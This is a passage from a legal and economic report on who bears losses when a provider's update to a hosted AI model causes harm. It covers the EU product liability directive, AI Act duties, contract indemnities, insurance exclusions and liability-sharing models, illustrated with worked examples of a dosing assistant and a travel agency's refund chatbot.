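US courts have not settled whether a hosted model is a product or whether an update counts as a new sale. The European Union has legislated on both points. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, treats software as a product, and generally keeps manufacturers responsible for products they can still update. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. No court has applied it yet, so lawyers have to work out its effect on model updates from its wording.

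The directive would greatly help the patient who took the wrong dose but would not help the travel agency or its customers, who lost only money.

### Software as a product

The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but do not bind them, remove most of the doubt about whether hosted models are products. Under the recitals, software is a product whether it sits on the user's device or the supplier runs it in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A provider would gain little by calling its model a service, because the directive treats a digital service as a component of any product that needs it to work.

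The provider's best remaining argument is that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader's skin reacted badly, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could compare a wrong dose to that column, much as it would cite the mushroom book in a US court. The patient has the stronger argument, though, because the newspaper only printed a person's advice, while the dosing assistant is software that produces its own, and the new directive expressly covers AI systems.

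A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. A general warning is not enough to make a dangerous product safe, so the health company could not rely on a notice that its assistant makes mistakes. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so the patient could not win just by showing that the old version gave fewer wrong doses. The patient would have to argue that nobody expects a dosing assistant to be wrong in a quarter of its answers.

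### Control that continues through updates

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defense except for defects caused by software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so the provider of a hosted model keeps control until it retires the model.

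The health company probably has control too, even though it cannot change the model itself, because control includes agreeing to let someone else supply a component or its updates. The company built the provider's model into its assistant and accepted terms that allow changes. Even if it did not agree to this particular update, the recitals treat a component as within a manufacturer's control when the manufacturer presents it as part of its own product.

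This makes the patient's case much simpler than it would be under US law. The patient has to prove that the assistant was defective when it gave the dose, but does not have to prove that an update caused the defect. The companies are liable if the model was dangerous from the start, and if the update made it dangerous, they cannot use the update's date as a defense. The date would still matter when the two companies argue over who should bear the cost.

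The same rule applies to a missing update if the product needed it to stay safe. If a provider learns that a pinned version gives dangerous answers but leaves it unchanged because it promised deployers a fixed model, that promise would not protect it from a claim by an injured patient. The directive therefore gives providers a reason to move deployers off old versions, even though those deployers wanted stability.

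A provider could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but it would have to show that even the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product was insufficient. Showing that the provider itself didn't know would not be enough. This defense would be hard to prove if 200 test questions about doses would have revealed the problem. Member states may also remove the defense, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith.

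### Which products and countries the new rules reach

Many of the models in use on December 9, 2026 will have been on the market for months, so the old rules will continue to apply to them. An update can change that. If an update substantially modifies a product, the recitals treat the result as a new product that reaches the market on the day of the change. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

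1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The table applies this test to a model that a provider released in October 2026.

| What the provider does in January 2027 | Rules likely to apply afterward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Old |
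| Adds a safety filter that barely changes the answers | Old |
| Adds a filter that unexpectedly makes wrong doses far more common | New |
| Redirects the alias to a model first released that month | New |

The first two rows are less certain for a deployer that signs up after December 8. For physical goods, the relevant date under EU law is when each individual item reached the market, and it is unclear how that rule applies to one hosted model shared by thousands of customers. Whether the old or new directive applies could decide a case, because lawyers disagreed about whether the old one covered software at all.

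A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims expire, while a smaller update does not. A similar US rule restarts the expiry period for new aircraft parts.

Member states have until December 9 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on December 4.

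If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. They generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company, although a patient who loses out may be able to claim compensation from the state.

### Claims against both companies

A company that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer. The health company is therefore liable for its dosing assistant even if the provider's model caused the whole problem. The provider is also liable, as the maker of a defective component. The directive has no exception for suppliers of general-purpose components, whom US law often protects. Besides the defenses open to every manufacturer, the provider can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the dosing assistant or from instructions the health company gave it. That would be difficult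 if the health company had changed nothing and the errors began on the day of the update.

In the earlier California example, the patient could collect only $640,000 of a $1 million loss from the health company. Under the directive, the patient could collect the full amount from either the health company or the provider, although national law decides how much pain and suffering is worth. If the health company could pay only $300,000, the patient could collect the remaining $700,000 from the provider.

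Companies cannot limit this liability by contract, and member states cannot cap it by law. The twelve-month cap in a provider's terms therefore has no effect on the patient's claim. It may still limit how much of its payment one company can recover from the other.

If the provider is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the provider's authorized representative in the EU. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who might be liable on this basis, although the directive does not specifically mention representatives appointed under the Act.

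### Deployers that modify the model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes liable as a manufacturer. This rule was written with refurbished goods in mind, but it also fits a deployer that downloads a model, trains it further and sells the result.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of adapting a general model, from writing instructions to connecting it to the company's documents to further training. They argue that a company that makes substantial changes should become both a manufacturer under the directive and a provider under the AI Act. Their test for substantial changes combines the amount of computing used with a review of the risks the changes create or increase. The health company would be liable regardless of this test, because it sells the assistant under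 its own name. The test would matter more to the model's provider, which might argue that the health company's changes had ended the provider's responsibility.

That argument is weaker if the provider offers the further training on its own platform. The directive treats modifications that a manufacturer authorizes as within the manufacturer's control, and its rule on third parties covers only changes outside that control.

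Hacker and Holweg also propose keeping a copy of the base model, so that experts can test whether a harmful answer came from the original or from the deployer's changes. If the unmodified model behaves well in standard tests, they think it reasonable to blame the customization. After an upstream update, experts would also need to test the customization with both the old and new base models, because it may have been safe with the old one and unsafe with the new one. Standard tests might not include the kind of question the deployer's system receives.

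### Disclosure and presumptions

Civil courts in many EU countries have never allowed anything like US discovery. But under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to compile material, so a provider might have to summarize its release logs and test results for the patient.

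The patient would do well to sue both companies, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at a defendant's disposal, and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the patient sued only the health company, the provider's test results might stay out of reach. Reed Smith warns that disclosure may extend to communications with in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as privileged. A provider could therefore find it harder than Workday did to withhold tests its lawyers had directed.

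The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but several presumptions make this easier:

- **Refusal to disclose.** If a defendant does not hand over evidence it has been ordered to disclose, the court presumes a defect.
- **Broken safety rules.** The court presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
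- **Obvious malfunction.** The court presumes a defect if the product plainly failed during ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.
- **Typical harm.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused an injury of the kind it typically causes.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect too hard to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely.

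The last presumption could be the most useful against an AI company. Under the recitals, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works. The patient still needs some evidence, such as the saved answer and reports of similar errors. A defendant can rebut any presumption, for instance by showing that the model gives the right dose every time it is asked the same question. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions of the difficulty test, which may conflict with the directive because member states generally cannot depart from its rules.

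### What the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses under the directive, so a company cannot. However, an insurer that has taken over an injured person's claim can pursue it.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. Damage to a laptop used for both work and home is therefore covered, but the loss of files used for both is not. The old €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own.

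| Loss after an upstream update | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A traveler loses $300 on a wrongly promised refund | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The travel agency loses $700,000 | No, it is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| A patient is injured by a wrong dose | Yes, against the health company and the provider |
| The patient's health insurer pays for treatment | Yes, if it has taken over the patient's claim |
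| An AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, if they cannot be restored for free |
| An employer's software starts rejecting applicants of one ethnic group | No, discrimination is outside the directive |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brands. They will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. People with financial losses keep whatever rights they have in contract, consumer law or national tort law.

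### When a company becomes a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates companies but does not itself provide compensation. It also uses "provider" more broadly, to include a company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, even if another company supplies the model. The health company is therefore the provider of its dosing assistant, while a company such as OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose model.

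Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems covered by certain EU product safety laws and those used in eight listed areas, such as employment and education. As adopted in 2024, Article 25 turns another company into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
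3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants would fall into the third situation, but the travel agency would not, because answering questions about refunds isn't a high-risk use. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The health company therefore has a reason to ask a model provider for more than its standard terms.

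An upstream update raises a harder question, because the health company's assistant could stop meeting the Act's requirements even though the company changed nothing. The company might argue that the model provider substantially modified the system, since Article 25 covers third parties as well as deployers. The model provider would answer that it changed only its own model, and neither argument has been tested.

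These rules will have little practical effect for some time. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the package delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies that rely on Article 25 will need to check the amended text.

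A deployer can also become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying one. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating the deployer as a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Few deployers come close to that. Hacker and Holweg's proposal to consider risk as well as computing power would cover more of them.

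### What a model provider must tell downstream firms

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build the models into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The information must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own duties. It includes the model's intended tasks, its release date, how to integrate it and the kinds of data used in training. The travel agency is entitled to this information even though its assistant is not high-risk.

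The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, is more specific. Signatories to the version published in July 2025 agree to update their documentation when a model changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep the old documentation for ten years. They also agree to answer downstream companies' requests for more information, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

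So a provider must refresh its information after an update, but this is much less than a change notice. The documentation describes the model in general terms, and those descriptions could all stay true even if a new version were eight times as likely to promise a wrong refund. The duty also concerns the model, so it may not cover version drift. Neither Article 53 nor the code gives deployers a fixed period of warning before a change.

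Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar weakness in how the Act treats AI agents. They argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility being spread among several companies. An upstream update also makes the assumption of stable risks less reliable, even if the deployer's product is a simple chatbot.

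The Act's timing leaves another gap, because a provider may shut down an older model before having to comply. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI is due to shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, the model whose decisions changed in Facchini's audit, seven months before that deadline.

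### Claiming damages for a breach of the AI Act

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to connect the AI Act to claims for compensation. It would have helped people suing over a company's fault by letting courts presume that the company's breach of certain duties, including some in the AI Act, caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the product liability directive, the proposal would have covered financial losses wherever national law already compensated them.

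The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate on October 22, 2026. Arba Kokalari, the center-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But under the Act, regulators can fine a company without compensating the person it harmed.

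A breach of the Act can still help an injured person under the product liability directive, which presumes that a product is defective if it broke safety rules. The Act's accuracy and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems seem to be rules of this kind. Article 53 fits less well because it concerns information for other companies. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so for now the patient would do better to rely on other safety laws. For example, if the health company sold its assistant without a certificate required by EU medical device law, the patient could use that breach now.

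The travel agency would have to rely on national law. In Germany, a company that breaches a statute meant to protect others can owe them damages, even for purely financial loss. The agency could argue that Article 53 is such a statute because it requires providers to give companies like the agency information. The provider would answer that its purpose is to help those companies comply with the Act, not to protect their profits. French law is more favorable to the agency because courts there generally treat the breach of a legal duty as fault and have no general bar on claims for purely financial loss.

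Causation would remain a problem in either country. The agency would have to show that up-to-date documentation would have led it to catch the errors sooner. A revised description of the model's intended tasks and release date might have prompted the agency to test its assistant, but it would not have revealed the rise in wrong refund promises.

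## Indemnities, recourse and insurance

A company that has paid for another company's mistake can try to pass the cost on. It may have an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses from specified claims), a right of recourse against others who share responsibility, or insurance. What it can recover depends largely on why it owed the money, so the health company has options that the travel agency lacks.

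### What providers agree to cover

Providers began offering indemnities to business customers in 2023, when the main worry was copyright. Proskauer tracked that year's announcements from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. These indemnities still cover little besides intellectual property. Anthropic's commercial terms commit it to defend a deployer against a claim that the deployer's paid use of the service, or the model's output, violates "any third-party intellectual property right", and to pay the resulting judgment. OpenAI makes a similar promise to its API customers.

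If an update caused the model to begin copying passages from a guidebook, these indemnities would require the provider to defend the travel agency against the guidebook's publisher. Travelers who were wrongly promised refunds don't allege infringement, so the provider owes the agency nothing for their claims.

The indemnities also have exclusions. OpenAI offers no indemnity for beta services. For its other services, the indemnity does not apply if the deployer ignored or switched off safety features, modified the answer, or used it "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. Read literally, that last exclusion could cover almost every deployer, because deployers use the API to build the model into their own products. Anthropic has a similar exclusion but applies it only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

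Ordinary users get less protection than businesses do. Newman and Sawicki found that the terms of widely available AI tools don't protect these users against infringement claims, although some providers' publicity suggests otherwise. They also found that nearly all the terms require users to compensate the provider.

Broader indemnities exist in related markets. In one contract, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, agreed to cover claims arising from "a Security Incident" as well as intellectual property and privacy claims, unless the customer's own act or omission caused the incident.

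### What deployers agree to cover

After a harmful update, a deployer's promises to the provider can matter more than the provider's promises to the deployer. Under Anthropic's terms, the deployer must cover claims against Anthropic that are "related to" inputs from the deployer or its users, or to use that violates Anthropic's policies. An input is anything submitted to the model, including a patient's question about a dose. If the patient sued Anthropic over the answer, Anthropic could argue that the deployer has to pay.

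The health company would have several replies. The clause seems aimed at harmful inputs, such as private or stolen data, and the patient is complaining about the output. Neither side has to cover claims arising from the other's breach of the agreement or violation of law. California law, which governs these terms for US customers, also generally requires clear wording before one company has to pay for another's active negligence. Releasing an update without proper testing could count as active negligence.

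The health company would be in a weaker position if it had violated the provider's policy, for example by skipping a required professional check of medical answers. Anthropic's liability cap doesn't apply to either side's indemnity, so a deployer that pays $50,000 a year could owe the provider $1 million to cover a judgment won by a patient. An ordinary claim by the deployer against the provider would be capped at $50,000.

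### Sharing the cost of an injury

Even without an indemnity clause, the law may divide the cost of harm among the wrongdoers. Contribution lets a wrongdoer that paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. Equitable indemnity, which courts developed, does much the same. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed defendants to divide the cost according to fault.

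In the earlier California example, the patient's damages were $1 million, and a jury assigned 60% of the fault to the provider and 40% to the health company. The patient could collect $640,000 from the health company. The company's own share was $400,000, so it could claim the other $240,000 from the provider.

The travel agency would struggle to use either right. Both generally require the provider to be liable to the travelers too, and the economic loss rule probably prevents the travelers from suing it. In 1987, New York's highest court similarly refused contribution to an architect whom a school district had sued over a purely financial loss from a broken contract.

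A cap in the contract can also reduce the health company's claim. Anthropic's cap covers negligence and strict product liability, and applies to damages "arising out of or related to" the terms. The provider would argue that this includes a claim for contribution. The health company could answer that its claim comes from the patient's injury, which has nothing to do with the price of a software service. If the cap applies and the company pays $50,000 a year, it could recover at most $50,000 of its $240,000 claim. It might not recover even that, because the provider could argue that a payment to a patient is an excluded consequential loss.

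Arbitration and settlement can make recourse harder still. Anthropic's terms require arbitration of disputes with deployers, in San Francisco for US customers. If the patient sues only the health company in court, the jury's findings do not bind the provider, so the arbitrator could decide that the provider was not at fault. If the provider settles with the patient first and a California court finds that the settlement was made in good faith, the health company loses its claims for contribution and equitable indemnity, although the settlement reduces what the company still owes the patient.

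### Recourse in the European Union

Article 14 of the revised Product Liability Directive gives a company that has compensated an injured person a right to pursue the other companies liable for the same damage. The directive leaves the details to national law. Under Germany's 1989 product liability act, which the country's new law replaces, each company's share of the compensation depends mainly on how much of the damage it caused, unless the companies have agreed otherwise.

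Suppose the health company pays a patient €1 million and a court attributes 90% of the damage to the model. The company could then recover €900,000 from the provider. If a court enforced a cap equal to the €50,000 in annual fees, the company would recover €50,000 and bear the remaining €950,000 itself.

Whether the cap applies is uncertain, and no court has decided the point. The directive stops companies from limiting their liability to the injured person, but it doesn't clearly prohibit limits between companies. Article 12 allows one kind of waiver, in which a manufacturer agrees not to seek recourse against a very small or small company whose software it builds into its product. A health company could argue that lawmakers would not have needed this exception if large providers could rely on such waivers. The provider would answer that Article 14 defers to national law, which usually lets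 businesses divide risks as they like.

Deployers that owe consumers money even though no one was injured may be helped by a separate right. Under Article 20 of the Digital Content Directive, a trader that is liable to a consumer because of an earlier company in the supply chain can pursue that company. The language-tutoring app that refunded €60,000 after an update could try to use this right against its provider. National law again decides which company the trader can pursue and on what conditions.

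### Which insurance policies might respond

Most businesses buy liability insurance, which pays what they owe to others, and some also insure against their own losses. Until recently, few policies mentioned AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary policies covered AI losses by not excluding them, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI".

| Policy | What it usually covers | The agency's refunds | The patient's injury |
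|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' claims for financial loss from faulty services or technology | The best fit | Often excluded |
| Cyber | Data breaches, attacks and some income lost when systems fail | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Commercial general liability (CGL) | Bodily injury, property damage and some advertising claims | No, because the loss is only money | The best fit |

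Insurers partly support this reading. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* treats wrong advice from a model as a possible E&O loss and a chatbot's leak of personal data as a cyber incident. According to Jones Day (2026), cyber or property policies may also cover business interruption involving AI, such as the failure of a logistics platform. But the agency would struggle to claim business interruption because its assistant never went down.

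Liability policies commonly exclude payments that the policyholder makes without the insurer's consent. If the agency honored all 2,100 extra promises at once to protect its reputation, its E&O insurer could refuse to reimburse it.

The payout also depends on how the insurer counts claims. Suppose the agency must pay the first $10,000 of each claim, its deductible. If the insurer treats each traveler's $300 as a separate claim, it pays nothing. If it treats them all as one claim because one update caused them, it pays up to $620,000 of the $630,000.

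### The new AI exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They can remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, advertising injury or all of these. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) applies to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a trained model that can create content or responses, including text, so a hosted language model plainly qualifies.

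By July 31, insurers' filings with state regulators included 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force, according to a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance seller (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). There had been none in mid-2025. These figures count filings, not policies, so they show that insurers may use the exclusions but not how many customers have them. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), lists Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W. R. Berkley among the insurers that had filed exclusions by April.

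The ISO forms would hurt the health company most. General liability insurance would otherwise cover a patient's injury from a wrong dose, but the forms would exclude it because it arises out of generative AI, whether or not an update caused the error. The travel agency would lose no coverage, because a general liability policy would not have covered its refunds anyway.

Harder cases will depend on how broadly courts read "arising out of". Rosanes gives the example of a contractor that uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job and later faces a claim over the work. Many courts read the phrase broadly, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. If a software supplier's update adds a language model to a scheduling tool that had none, a clinic that uses the tool could lose part of its insurance without changing anything itself.

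Some exclusions are much broader and do threaten the agency. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, sets out an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI by anyone, specifically including promises "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". An E&O policy with that wording would not cover the agency's refunds. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, attributes similar wording to Berkley.

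Insurance brokers disagree about how far AI exclusions have spread. In *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, Big "I" found them in E&O and management policies but considered cyber cover largely intact. In *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, Jeziorski (2026) reports that they have reached cyber renewals too. He also reports, without giving figures, that insurers increasingly deny technology E&O claims when a model promises refunds that the company's contracts don't support. Jeziorski runs a brokerage that could profit from selling replacement cover.

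Insurers have particular reason to be cautious about model updates. As Lyons notes, AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little loss history to help them set a price. An insurer usually relies on its customers having accidents at different times, but if it covers 100 deployers of the same model, one update could make all of them claim in the same week.

### Policies that pay when a model gets worse

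A few insurers sell cover designed for declining AI performance. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered it since 2018. Its policies can back a provider's guarantee to customers, and its *aiSelf* policy covers businesses against underperformance and drift in their own or purchased AI. Before setting a price, Munich Re examines how the model is updated and monitored, which a deployer of a hosted model may be unable to explain.

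Mosaic, another insurer, works with Munich Re to offer up to €15 million of cover when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in a guarantee between the provider and its customer, according to The Royal Gazette. This cover is little use to the travel agency, because its provider guarantees no level of accuracy. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that the product complements cyber and E&O policies, which continue to cover outages and negligent deployment.

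Deployers can buy their own liability cover from Armilla. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the policy, led by the insurer Chaucer, covers invented answers and "model drift", meaning any decline in performance over time. A single mistake isn't enough for a claim. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* gives the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

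Testudo planned a policy for companies that build other firms' generative AI into their operations, for example in customer service chatbots. According to Big "I", the policy would cover customers' financial losses from errors in a model's answers. Testudo did not plan to insure the companies that develop the models.

Customers can be paid faster under Armilla's warranty than under ordinary liability insurance. Michael Giuliano, a broker quoted by GARP (2025), compares the warranty to a performance guarantee, whereas under a typical errors and omissions (E&O) policy the customer would have to sue the technology provider first.

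Whether the agency receives anything depends on the policy's accuracy target. Its assistant went from 99.5% correct to 96%, so a policy that pays only below 95% would pay nothing. At 96%, the assistant would make 2,400 wrong promises in 60,000 conversations. A policy with a 99% target would not cover the first 600, but if it paid $300 for each of the other 1,800, the agency would receive $540,000.

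Even that depends on the period over which the insurer measures accuracy. Over a 90-day quarter with ten bad days, the assistant's average error rate would be about 0.9%, which meets the 99% target, so the insurer would owe nothing.

### Dividing the $700,000

Under its twelve-month cap, the agency can recover at most $120,000 from the provider, and only if it proves a breach. The agency or its insurer therefore bears at least $580,000. The table compares other terms and findings. Every row except the indemnity row applies only if the agency has proved a breach.

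| Terms and findings | Provider pays | Agency or its insurer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $120,000, and the contract also excludes the refunds as consequential loss | About $3,300 | About $696,700 |
| Cap of $120,000, and the refunds count | $120,000 | $580,000 |
| Cap of three times annual fees, and the refunds count | $360,000 | $340,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity for all losses from unannounced changes | $700,000 | $0 |
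| Gross negligence, which lifts the cap and the exclusion | $700,000 | $0 |

Raising the cap helps the agency little unless it also negotiates to narrow or remove the exclusion of consequential losses. If the exclusion applies, the agency would recover only about $3,300, even with a cap of $360,000.

The indemnity's wording matters as much as its size. If the provider copied the structure of Anthropic's current promise, the indemnity would cover only judgments and provider-approved settlements. The agency would get nothing for refunds it paid voluntarily and would bear at least part of the $70,000 for investigation and legal work. Under a well-drafted indemnity, the agency would not have to prove a breach, but it would still have to prove that an unannounced change caused the loss.

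Gross negligence would produce the same payment but is much harder to prove, as Delta's continuing case against CrowdStrike suggests. If the agency is sure of the $120,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of proving gross negligence, trying to prove it would add $58,000 to its recovery on average, and the extra legal work could easily cost more than that.

The agency's delay could reduce these figures. If a court decided that a careful company would have caught the problem in two days, it would count only $126,000 in refunds and the $70,000 in costs, for a total of $196,000. The agency could still recover $120,000 under the original cap, and it would recover the full $196,000 under the higher cap or with a finding of gross negligence.

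Suppose the agency recovers $120,000 from the provider and has an E&O policy with a $50,000 deductible and no AI exclusion. The insurer agrees to treat the travelers' claims as one and pays $580,000 of the $630,000, which leaves the agency with the $50,000 deductible and the $70,000 in costs. Many US courts let a policyholder recover its uninsured losses before the insurer shares in the money, unless the policy provides otherwise. If the agency keeps the provider's $120,000, it has no loss and the insurer bears $580,000. If the insurer takes the money first, the agency bears $120,000 and the insurer $460,000. If the policy had the chatbot exclusion, the agency would keep the $120,000 and bear the remaining $580,000 itself.

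## Proposals for change notice, stable versions and shared liability

The travel agency bears most of its $700,000 loss under the terms that providers usually offer. Researchers, lawmakers and campaigners have proposed rules that would prevent such losses or shift part of them to the provider. Economists who study accident law compare rules like these by their total cost, which is the harm plus the money people spend to avoid it. For them, who pays matters mainly because it affects who takes precautions.

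### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to weigh the cost of prevention against the cost of the harm.

Rane gives reasons in *The Foreseeability Paradox* to think this party is the provider. Ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behavior, and the companies that could predict it by studying their models have the least incentive to do so. However, the provider of the model behind an agency's refund assistant knows when the model will change but doesn't know the agency's refund rules. The agency knows which questions to test.

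In this invented example, a provider serves 1,000 deployers, and each faces an expected loss of $7,000 from an update. Notifying all of them costs the provider $50,000. A deployer that receives notice can run a $2,000 test that cuts its expected loss to $1,000.

| Cost of one update | No notice | Notice, and every deployer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Giving notice | $0 | $50,000 |
| Deployers' tests | $0 | $2,000,000 |
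| Expected losses | $7,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $7,000,000 | $3,050,000 |

Without notice, a deployer would have to monitor the model constantly, which would cost $9,000 per update. That is more than the expected loss, so none of these deployers does this. The travel agency has more at stake and could justify daily tests on its own.

Notice of model changes saves each deployer $4,000 and costs $50 per deployer, so deployers should be willing to pay for it. The market may still not supply it, because deployers cannot easily check that a provider announces every change, and few small customers negotiate their terms. A provider that advertises its notices also reminds buyers that its models change.

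### Why full provider liability could backfire

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in 1980 that when both sides can prevent harm, a party that always gets full compensation takes too little care. If the provider in the example had to cover every loss, a deployer would gain nothing by spending $2,000 on the test. No deployer would test, so notice would be useless and the total cost would return to $7 million. The provider would pay at first, then raise its price by about $7,000 per deployer for each update.

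A better rule would make the provider pay for deployers' losses only if it gave no notice. The provider would then spend $50,000 on notice instead of risking $7 million. Deployers would test because they would bear their own losses after a notice, and the total cost would be $3.05 million.

That rule gives the provider no reason to improve its testing once it has sent the notice. Suppose it could spend $200,000 on tests that would catch half the remaining faults and save deployers $500,000. It would do so only if it bore more than 40% of the remaining losses. Deployers would keep testing only if the provider bore less than two-thirds, because above that share the $2,000 test would save them less than it cost. With an equal split, both sides would test and the total would fall to $2.75 million.

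Courts won't have figures like these. Shavell's analysis suggests the cruder solution of making the provider liable unless the deployer failed to take reasonable care. Deployers would then test to protect their claims.

This reasoning applies less to the deployer's customers. A patient cannot test a hosted model, and few people would be less careful about taking a wrong dose because they expected compensation. The law can therefore compensate the patient in full and still divide the cost between the two companies so that both have a reason to be careful.

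### A formal model of AI liability

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this problem for AI errors. A user, who corresponds to the deployer, decides whether to take a risky action on an AI system's recommendation, such as treating a patient. The action brings a benefit, but in bad circumstances it causes a larger harm to someone else. When the system is unreliable, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The user can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes some of the unreliable ones. The developer can spend money to make the system more likely to be reliable, but buyers can't see how much it has spent.

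If the user pays for the harm, it checks the system whenever checking is worthwhile. The developer then invests nothing in reliability, because buyers won't pay more for reliability they cannot see. If the developer pays for the harm, it invests in reliability, but the user may stop checking. A user worried about its reputation may instead check too much or avoid the system.

With the paper's sample figures, its formulas imply that a liable user will check the system's recommendation if the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range the user ignores the system, and above it the user follows the recommendation without checking. A user who isn't liable never checks. In the general model, making the user liable can produce a better total result than making the developer liable only within such a middle range. Once the technology is good enough, making the developer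 liable is always better.

Splitting liability combines some advantages of both rules, and the best split depends on whether investment or checking matters more. De Chiara and colleagues also find that if everyone could observe the system's accuracy, making the user liable would be enough, because buyers would pay for a better system. That supports requiring providers to publish test results for each version, since deployers can't tell from a change notice whether the model got worse.

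The model does not include updates. An update can make a system less reliable after the user has decided it doesn't need checking, which weakens the case for relying on developer liability alone. The model also assumes that both sides can pay for the harm, and some deployers can't.

### Notice periods and pinned versions in contracts

Deployers could ask for four promises in their contracts:

1. The provider will keep a pinned version, including its default settings, unchanged for a stated period.
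2. It will give a fixed number of days' notice before retiring the version or making a change to how it serves it that is likely to alter the answers.
3. It will run the old and new versions side by side during the notice period.
4. The deployer may leave without paying the rest of its minimum spend.

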